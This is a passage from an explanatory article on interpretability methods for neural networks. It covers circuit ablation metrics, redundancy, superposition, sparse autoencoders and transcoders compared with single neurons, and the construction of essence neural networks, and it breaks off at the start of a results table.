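Most behaviour depends on many units, so researchers also test whole circuits. They choose a behaviour score, such as the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. They then measure it for the full model, with everything ablated, with only the circuit working and with only the rest working. Two ratios summarise the results:

circuit faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

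circuit completeness = (rest alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose the behaviour score is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.65 for the circuit alone and 0.85 for the rest alone:

circuit faithfulness = (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9

circuit completeness = (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Arora and colleagues used these formulas with mean ablation to evaluate their neuron circuits in Llama.

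A bad circuit can still get good values. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about components that push against the right answer. Suppose that helpful components add 7 to the behaviour score and harmful ones subtract 3.5, raising it from 0.5 to 4.0. A circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones also scores 0.5 + 3.5 = 4.0. Outside the circuit, the remaining helpful components cancel the harmful ones, leaving a score of 0.5. The circuit therefore gets a perfect 1 and 0 despite leaving out all of these components.

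The replacement value matters here too. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, with one such value, keeping only the circuit did no better than keeping a random set of attention heads or no heads at all. With activations swapped in from closely matched prompts, the circuit looked much better. On one version of the task, the full model favoured the right answer by 0.55. Keeping only the circuit lowered this margin by 0.28, compared with 0.65 for a random set of about the same size and 0.69 for no heads.

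Interpreting completeness also requires random sets for comparison. In *Query Circuits* (2025), the parts outside a circuit scored between 0.1 and 0.2 on two sets of exam questions, but so did random circuits. The score on those tasks doesn't go much below 0.1.

Finally, a circuit's test score can include the effect of connections that nobody selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the connections in a circuit with keeping every outgoing connection from its components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

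### Redundant neurons

Suppose two neurons each output 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "dog" when their sum is above 0.5. On a photograph of a dog:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 2 | Dog |
| Ablated | Working | 1 | Dog |
| Working | Ablated | 1 | Dog |
| Ablated | Ablated | 0 | Not a dog |

Someone who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network can't recognise dogs without the pair.

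Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also running the swap in the other direction. On a photograph of a cat, both neurons are at 0. Swapping in the dog activation for either one raises the sum to 1 and changes the answer to "dog", which reveals each neuron's effect. But if the threshold were 1.5, so that the network needed both neurons to answer "dog", ablating either one would change the answer for the dog, while swapping in only one dog activation would not change the answer for the cat. It is best to run both tests, since ablation shows whether an activation is necessary and the reverse swap shows whether it is sufficient.

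Similarly, when researchers ablate certain attention heads in a language model, other heads that normally do little take over part of their work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* that such backups make up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a component that normally adds 1.0 to the score would appear to add only about 0.3 when ablated.

Testing groups of neurons catches more redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly. The digit network's 454 hidden neurons form 102,831 pairs and about 15 million groups of three. Llama 3.1 8B has over 100 billion pairs of neurons, so researchers have to guess which groups are worth testing.

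### The dispute over selective neurons

An early dispute turned on what ablations should measure. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mostly to one class matter more than others. They defined a neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

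Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and measured the effect on the loss. In a network trained on MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though this came mostly from the early layers. The researchers warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading. They set ablated units to zero rather than to their average activations because the averages did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks.

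In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. A 50-point loss in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.14 points.

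With that many classes, some will do badly by chance after any ablation. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random mixtures of units, which hurt the worst-hit classes less than ablating real units did. Ablating more selective units also tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. The two results are compatible, because a unit can be vital for bedrooms and still hardly matter on average across classes.

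Researchers then asked whether networks need selective units at all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that penalised selectivity during training and found that networks can manage without it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating units in a trained network can't settle whether networks need selective units. But even if another network could do without a bed detector, the one being studied may still use its own. Zhou and colleagues' result is more relevant to explaining a particular network, and the practical lesson is to report damage separately for each class or task.

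### Circuits that recur, and circuits that are specific

A circuit can pass an ablation test on average without describing how the model handles individual inputs. It can also pass because the whole model depends on it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both problems in five language models with two to four billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and science questions.

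For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each unit affected the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units they kept for at least half of the examples. They did this twice, first with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units, then with single MLP neurons.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of an example's units that are in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
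| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of large components recur across examples, but ablating the addition circuit harms addition barely more than ablating another task's circuit does. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they omit nearly all of the neurons that matter for any one example. On most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size, so this comparison alone would not have revealed either problem. The pattern also held with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

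One exception was the neuron circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating it did not change accuracy on those sentences. The circuits also depended heavily on the method for ranking units. Two methods applied to the same task produced neuron circuits with an IoU of only 0.16, so at least one of them must have missed many neurons or included many it shouldn't have. Li and Subramani did not test larger models or tasks with several steps, where the results could differ.

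This is encouraging for explainable neurons because single neurons seem to do specialised work. But a fixed list of a few important neurons may be little help in explaining how the model reached a particular answer.

### Several explanations that all pass

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their small XOR network, each with about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of over 45,000 rival explanations. They could also match their two candidate algorithms to the network's neurons in 159 ways that passed every swap test.

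The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the two hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle, but the benefit levelled off after four gates. An explanation can easily fit a task with only four possible inputs, so these numbers may exaggerate the problem for more complex behaviour.

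Still, something similar happens in real language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that handle sentences like the one about Mary and John, with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit already found. The search found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, and the two shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time when run alone, and ablating either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

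Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several mechanisms for the same task, but their results give some reason to doubt this. Ablating the first circuit removes only 96 of the second circuit's connections, yet the model fails. The second circuit may therefore work only when the rest of the model is silent, in which case the search may have partly constructed a mechanism instead of finding one.

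Makou and colleagues offer a less radical interpretation, that two circuits with different connections may be two imperfect descriptions of one computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for a copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits contained different connections, but each worked almost as well on the others' words as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished between them.

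### What a passed test supports

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Unjustified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a neuron harms a behaviour more than ablating random neurons does | The behaviour depends on this neuron, for inputs like these | The neuron's label is right |
| Ablating a neuron changes nothing | The network can manage without this neuron alone | The neuron does nothing |
| A swap changes the answer as the label predicts | The neuron carries some of the information that differs between the two inputs | It carries nothing else, or does the same on other kinds of input |
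| Forcing a neuron on changes the answer | Its firing can push the output that way | The network normally works that way |
| A circuit scores close to 1 and 0, and random circuits don't | The circuit is enough for the behaviour, and the rest is not | The circuit is the only explanation, or is specific to this behaviour |

If a neuron in the digit network detects the loop of a 9, ablating it should hurt performance on 9s more than on 1s, and replacing its activation on a 4 with its activation on a 9 should make the network more likely to classify the 4 as a 9. The digit network is small enough to ablate every neuron and every pair of neurons, and to record how much performance drops on each digit. A large language model has too many pairs to check, so it is usually harder to show that a neuron doesn't matter than to show that it does.

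## Choosing between single neurons and learned features

Some neurons fire for several unrelated things, so no short label can fit them. *DUNE* (2026) describes three such neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google. One responds to web-page styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an early count in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns.

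For several years, many researchers responded by training a second network to rewrite a layer's activations as a list of features, then explaining those features instead of the neurons. During 2026, several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to work with than expected. Knowing why a network would produce polysemantic neurons helps in choosing between neurons and features.

### Three features in two neurons

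The best-known explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many features into a few hidden units and then recover them. They treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons give a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles but can fit three that are 120 degrees apart.

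Suppose the features are three kinds of object that might appear in a photograph:

dog = (1, 0), violin = (−0.5, 0.87), volcano = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. To check for a dog, the next layer takes the dot product of the two activations with the dog direction and applies the ReLU function, which turns a negative result into zero. It checks for violins and volcanoes in the same way.

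| In the photograph | The two activations | Dog, violin, volcano before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Violin | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog and violin | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, because it adds only negative values to the other two readouts and the ReLU sets those to zero. Two features active at once weaken each other by half, and all three cancel out. Without the ReLU, even the dog feature alone would leave −0.5 on the other readouts. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

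Whether this is worth doing depends on how often the features occur together. The alternative is to store dogs and violins perfectly and always guess the average for volcanoes. If each object appears independently in a share p of photographs, the average squared errors are:

three features, 120 degrees apart: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

two features, third one guessed: p − p²

The two errors are equal when p is one third. If each object appears in 1% of photographs, superposition has about 65 times less error (0.00015 against 0.0099). If each appears in half of them, superposition has more than twice as much error. Language models handle a huge number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models contain information about some people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and it would be wasteful to reserve a neuron for each.

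Superposition makes single neurons hard to label. The second activation in the example is 0.87 for a violin, −0.87 for a volcano and 0 for a dog, so it responds to two unrelated things. Rotating all three directions together would work equally well and give each activation a different mixture. The network can use any such rotation partly because its hidden units have no nonlinear function of their own. When Elhage and colleagues added one, features tended to line up with neurons. Some neurons then represented a single feature and others represented several, often in the same network.

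Many of the mixed neurons in these networks had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. That would explain why so many labels fit a neuron's strongest activations but not its weaker ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the networks were tiny and the data artificial, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise.

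### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It reads a layer's activations, x, turns them into a longer list of features, f, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constants. Training brings the rebuilt activations, x̂, close to x while keeping nearly all the features at zero, either by penalizing active features or by allowing only the strongest few to be active. Each column of D is one feature's direction. A sparse autoencoder with three features, trained on the two activations above, would ideally learn the directions for dog, violin and volcano.

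A transcoder is structured like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. It therefore imitates the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in the next.

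Both methods can produce a very long list of features, called a dictionary. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) mentions a report of 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that the number of features an MLP layer could compute with is roughly the square of its width, or a million features for a layer 1,000 neurons wide. If real layers come anywhere near that, they have too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

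Learned features also tend to score better than neurons on automated tests of explanations, and they can isolate concepts that no single neuron represents cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". The model used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, but transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons represented "red" much more cleanly.

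They also searched for units that detect 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the chosen transcoder feature fired on the phrase in the text that activated the feature most. The chosen neurons almost never did this, although they had scored nearly perfectly as detectors. A neuron can evidently help detect a phrase even if it responds mainly to other things.

### The costs of a dictionary

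The first drawback is reconstruction error. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned the three directions above and computes their values as in the table. For a photograph with a dog and a violin, it gives the dog and violin features a value of 0.5 each and rebuilds the activations as (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the original (0.5, 0.87). Researchers can add the missing half back as an "error term", but then part of the explanation is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret.

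Features can also split or absorb one another. A small dictionary may have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for terriers, spaniels and greyhounds, so the number of concepts depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Absorption can happen because every greyhound is a dog. A sparse autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by including the dog direction in the greyhound feature and leaving the dog feature inactive. The dog feature then fires for every dog except greyhounds, which is harder to notice than splitting because the "dog" label looks right unless someone tests it on a greyhound. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see splitting or absorption in their transcoders by default, so these problems may depend on the method.

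The most serious drawback of learned features is that they depend on choices made in training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other. That is barely more than the 20,480 units obtained by counting the positive and negative activations of the layer's neurons separately. Increasing the number of features from 256,000 to a million added fewer than 2,000 matches.

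The features that training finds can depend heavily on where they start. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's two training methods, features that didn't resemble any neuron often stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. When the features started from the neurons' directions instead, the share that ended up resembling a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. If two very different dictionaries fit a layer equally well, it is hard to argue that either one is the list of features the network uses.

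### Neurons against features on the same task

Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits need learned features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of four kinds of sentence in which the next verb must agree with the subject, from "The parents" (followed by "are") to "The athlete that the managers like" (followed by "does"). They paired each opening with one that requires the other verb form, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each kind, they ranked the model's units on 300 pairs, kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit, and measured the circuit's faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

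Earlier comparisons had used an MLP layer's outputs as the baseline for learned features. These are the numbers the layer adds to the residual stream after its second set of weights has mixed all the neurons together. As with the stream's own entries, there is no reason to expect each number to mean something individually. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, which are the actual neurons, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. Much of the apparent advantage of learned features had come from using the wrong baseline.

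Sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits until the researchers also changed how they ranked the units. Swapping every neuron's activation separately would be slow, so they estimated the effects:

estimated effect = (activation on the sentence − activation on its twin) × slope

The slope is how much the behaviour score changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 1.2 for "The parents" and 0.2 for "The parent", and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is (1.2 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.5. But in a deep network, the slope can change between those two activations. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages the slope at several points between them, which is slow and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the sentence, so that the rest behaves like a linear function with a single slope.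 They used this approximation only to choose the circuit, which they then tested in the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons (about 0.04% of the model's total) were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness, matching sparse autoencoder features. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked units without the twin sentences, which matters because most real text has no twin.

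Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a circuit faithfulness of over 80%. A diagram of that size is unreadable, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The tracing identified 257 neurons for this question. From these, the researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, written by Choi and colleagues' automatic method, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

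To test the six groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each one's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of them changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth, the "state" group, didn't change the top answer. For most of the 50 such questions tested, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

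This is good evidence that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, but weaker evidence that the neurons involved have clear meanings, because the researchers left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some of the 23 they kept also have awkward descriptions. One "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

### Transcoder features that are really neurons

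Neurons and transcoder features may perform similarly because many of the features are neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the directions that each transcoder feature reads from and writes to with those of every neuron in the same layer. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its directions closely matched those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

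They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, with the highest share in the largest model, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations, because they fire more often than other features. Neuron features were much less common in early layers.

Neuron features also accounted for most of the transcoders' accuracy in modeling the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder and the original MLP would respond to small changes in their input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the match was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The neuron features alone gave the same score, while the other features alone gave about 0.05. The other features helped rebuild the layer's output but were of little use for predicting how the layer would respond to a different input.

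Replacing MLP layers with their most active neurons, adjusted by a simple linear correction, kept the model's predictions closer to the original than replacing them with transcoders did, but the transcoders rebuilt the layers' outputs more accurately. The transcoders also captured the specific phrases and the clean "red" that the neurons missed, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. They tested only first-order responses and mostly English text, so the result may not generalize.

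### How many neurons matter

Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task that researchers chose in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons without choosing the tasks first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages, recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer, and linked neurons that appeared together unusually often. A clustering program then divided the network of links into "communities", which they tested by ablation on another ten million passages.

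One community consists of six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. Without it, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Shilov and colleagues measured how much ablation changed the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities of the next token stay the same and grows as they change more. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on passages ending in "an". When they instead kept these six and four neurons that are active on nearly everything, and ablated the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

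These six neurons are redundant, like the dog neurons earlier, and ablating any one of them had almost no effect. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, ablating a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The method found thousands of communities, but they cover only part of what the model does. For 10.3% of new passages, a community of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of passages, a community could account for the contribution of at least 12 layers together. Many communities perform modest functions, such as completing common phrases (42%) or suppressing a particular token (20%). The method analyzes only the last token of each passage, so it may have missed communities that work across several positions.

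*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader measurement on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many small "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. By this measure, a small minority of neurons accounted for nearly all of the experts' contribution to the model's performance.

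That minority is still very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 38% to 21.5%. The paper also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%.

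A few hundred neurons can therefore be enough to explain one behaviour, but not everything a model does on an ordinary token. The two results are compatible because the agreement test measures only the choice between two verb forms. Anyone who calls a model's computation "sparse" should give the task and the absolute number of neurons, since 20% sounds much more manageable than 286,000.

### Whether each neuron has one meaning

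Neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic (having only one meaning each). Suppose a neuron fires for both plural subjects and recipes. In a test about athletes and managers, it will look like a plural detector, and ablating it will harm subject-verb agreement, just as ablating a real plural detector would. Conversely, a task could need 10,000 neurons even if each had exactly one meaning.

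Evidence about what neurons mean has to come from their activity across many kinds of text, and much of it depends on how strongly they fire. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the passages that activate a neuron have something recognisable in common. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole activation range.

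Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little. In the Qwen language model, neurons had most of their effect when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range. But in the image classifier ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng traced most of a neuron's effect to weaker activations. Ignoring weak activations might therefore be reasonable in Qwen but a serious mistake in ResNet-50.

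They also counted a neuron's meanings by its connections to other neurons, rather than by whether the texts that activate it are about the same thing. They traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later ones it affected, then grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. This is a sensible way to study computation, but a neuron that has one role by this standard can still be difficult to label.

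Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions did well in tests. Using a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, so a vague description could also have passed. A more demanding test replaced an ablated neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

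In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes the bolder argument that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. He thinks an apparent mixture of unrelated things is often one concept that has broadened. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

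Superposition predicts that neurons will mix more unrelated things when a network has fewer of them. Cammarata reports that this didn't happen when he trained modernised versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, a neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. This challenges superposition as an explanation for that network. The 90% estimate deserves less weight, because Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

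A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things can be much easier to understand once we look at what it adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have almost nothing in common, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. Its automatic description covers only when it fires and doesn't mention that name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

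That finding doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions. The John neuron still needs one explanation for when it fires and another for what it does. There is strong evidence that few neurons matter for some narrow tasks, and moderate evidence that a modern language model's neurons usually have one main role when they fire strongly. The evidence doesn't support the claim that each neuron has a single meaning over its whole range, and the Gemma neuron for equations and everyday prose is a counterexample.

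### Picking a unit

Neurons are the best starting point for studying a specific behaviour in a language model. They are already there, they leave no error term, and anyone who studies the same model will find the same ones. The results depend a lot on using the activations inside the MLP, treating positive and negative activations as separate units, and keeping only the strongest 64 or so in each layer for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend the last two for any comparison between neurons and learned features.

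Learned features are worth the extra work when the concept is very specific, arises in an early layer, or is spread across several polysemantic neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. It is sensible to train at least two transcoders from different random initializations and trust mainly the features that appear in all of them. If one of those features closely matches a neuron, explaining the neuron is simpler.

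Some jobs don't require a complete explanation of either kind. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice for someone who has good labels and only wants to catch harmful text. For changing a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

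Learned features are not enough if the goal is a network in which every neuron has a purpose that people can state. Even a perfect dictionary would explain only its own features and leave the polysemantic neurons as they were. To meet that goal, the network's neurons must not mix unrelated things, either because training discourages superposition or because the designers gave each neuron a purpose before training the rest of the network.

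## Building neurons from pairwise distinctions: essence neural networks

The training program for an essence neural network chooses each neuron's purpose before computing its weights, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the neuron is for. It picks two groups of examples, such as handwritten 4s with a closed top and 9s with a round loop, then finds weights that make the neuron fire for one group and not for the other.

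The name "essence neural network" comes from Aristotle, who thought that defining a thing's essence means naming the class it belongs to and its differentia, whatever sets it apart from the rest of that class. Paul Blazek's *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws*, in The Gradient, gives the standard example of a human as a rational animal, where "animal" is the class and rationality is the differentia. Many everyday classes have no single differentia. It is hard to name a visible feature that separates all fruit from all vegetables, but easy to tell an apple from a carrot. Blazek and Lin therefore split each class into subconcepts and distinguish those.

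Pairwise distinctions suit neurons because a neuron's boundary is flat. Blazek and Lin borrow a theory that each natural concept fills a convex region of the space of possible inputs, so anything between two members of a concept is also a member. A flat boundary can separate any two convex regions that don't overlap. Handwritten 4s as a whole probably don't fill a convex region, but 4s written in one particular way might.

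### From clusters to neurons

For labelled images, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide each class into subconcepts. The program starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. The user chooses the total number of clusters, which was 60 for the digit network. All ten digits share one stopping point, so a digit that people write in many ways gets more clusters.
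2. Separate the pairs. For every two subconcepts from different classes, the program fits a linear support-vector machine, which becomes a "differentia" neuron. It skips pairs from the same class.
3. Prune. For each subconcept, the program fits a provisional support-vector machine that uses only that subconcept's differentiae to separate it from the other classes. It drops the differentiae with the smallest weights and refits until the separation gets noticeably worse. It then deletes every differentia neuron that no subconcept still uses.
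4. Build a neuron for each subconcept. A new support-vector machine separates the subconcept from the other classes, this time using all the surviving differentia neurons.
5. Build a "concept" neuron for each class from the subconcept neurons. Gradient descent then adjusts these last weights so that the outputs work as probabilities.

A support-vector machine finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. It chooses the weights w and bias b that minimise

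½|w|² + C × sum of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

The sum runs over the training images x, where y is 1 for images in one group and −1 for images in the other. The gap is 2/|w| wide, so smaller weights mean a wider gap. The second term penalises images that lie inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary, and C sets the size of the penalty. The program multiplies the resulting w and b by a constant, which sets how steeply the firing rises at the boundary, and uses the scaled values as the neuron's weights and bias.

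Each hidden neuron has its own target, unlike those in an ordinary network. The 2020 abstract contrasts this "concept construction" with optimisation, which is a little misleading because fitting a support-vector machine is also optimisation. But the problem is small and has one best set of weights, which depends only on the images near the boundary, called support vectors. A researcher can therefore list the images that determined a differentia neuron's weights, which removes some of the training opacity described earlier.

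Blazek and Lin call the algorithm "non-gradient-based" in the abstract of the journal version, and Blazek told VentureBeat in *How neural networks simulate symbolic reasoning* that essence networks don't use gradient descent. In the 2020 version, gradient descent tuned the last layer and the steepness of the subconcept neurons. This tuning makes little difference to the explanation of the hidden neurons, because the support-vector machines have already fixed their boundaries. The journal version's abstract also drops the mention of NP-hard problems, which have no known fast general solution, and adds artificial general intelligence as a long-term goal.

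### Following one image

Suppose a small network only has to tell 4s from 9s. It has two subconcepts for each digit, which we can call open and closed 4s and round and straight 9s, although the program knows them only as numbered clusters. That makes four pairs and four differentia neurons, each of which fires above 0.5 if the image is more like the 4 than the 9. With invented numbers, a 4 with a closed top might give these results:

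| Differentia neuron | w·x + b | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Open 4 or round 9 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Open 4 or straight 9 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Closed 4 or round 9 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Closed 4 or straight 9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Suppose the neuron for each kind of 4 adds up the firing of its two differentiae, multiplies by 4 and subtracts 5. For the closed 4 neuron, this gives 4 × (0.95 + 0.73) − 5 = 1.7, which the sigmoid turns into a firing of 0.85. The open 4 neuron fires at 0.71. The neurons for the 9s do the same calculation with 1 minus each firing, because low firing indicates a 9. They fire at 0.01 and 0.09.

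Finally, each concept neuron adds the outputs of its two subconcepts and multiplies the sum by 3. The score is 4.7 for "4" and 0.3 for "9", which gives probabilities of about 99% and 1%. The network classifies the image as a 4 because it looks more like a 4 than a 9 in all four comparisons, most clearly when the alternative is a round 9.

The open 4 neuron fires fairly strongly even though the top of the 4 is closed. This is expected because the fourth step separates each subconcept only from other classes, so the program never trains the open 4 neuron not to fire for closed 4s. "Open 4" is therefore too narrow a description of what makes the neuron fire.

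If the two highest probabilities are within a factor of two of each other, the network can also "deliberate". If no subconcept neuron fires above 0.5, it raises all their biases together, and otherwise it lowers them, until one answer stands out. This is sensible because the biases all have the same meaning, though "deliberation" overstates what the network does. Blazek and Lin found that the procedure often improved accuracy, especially when there was little training data.

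### Accuracy, size and training time

For each task, Blazek and Lin also used gradient descent to train an ordinary network with the same layer sizes, and chose its batch size and training length by cross-validation. The first task in the table uses artificial images of horizontal or vertical rectangles, the second uses artificial images of convex or non-convex shapes, and the others use MNIST.

| Task | Essence error | Gradient error | Essence training | Gradient training |
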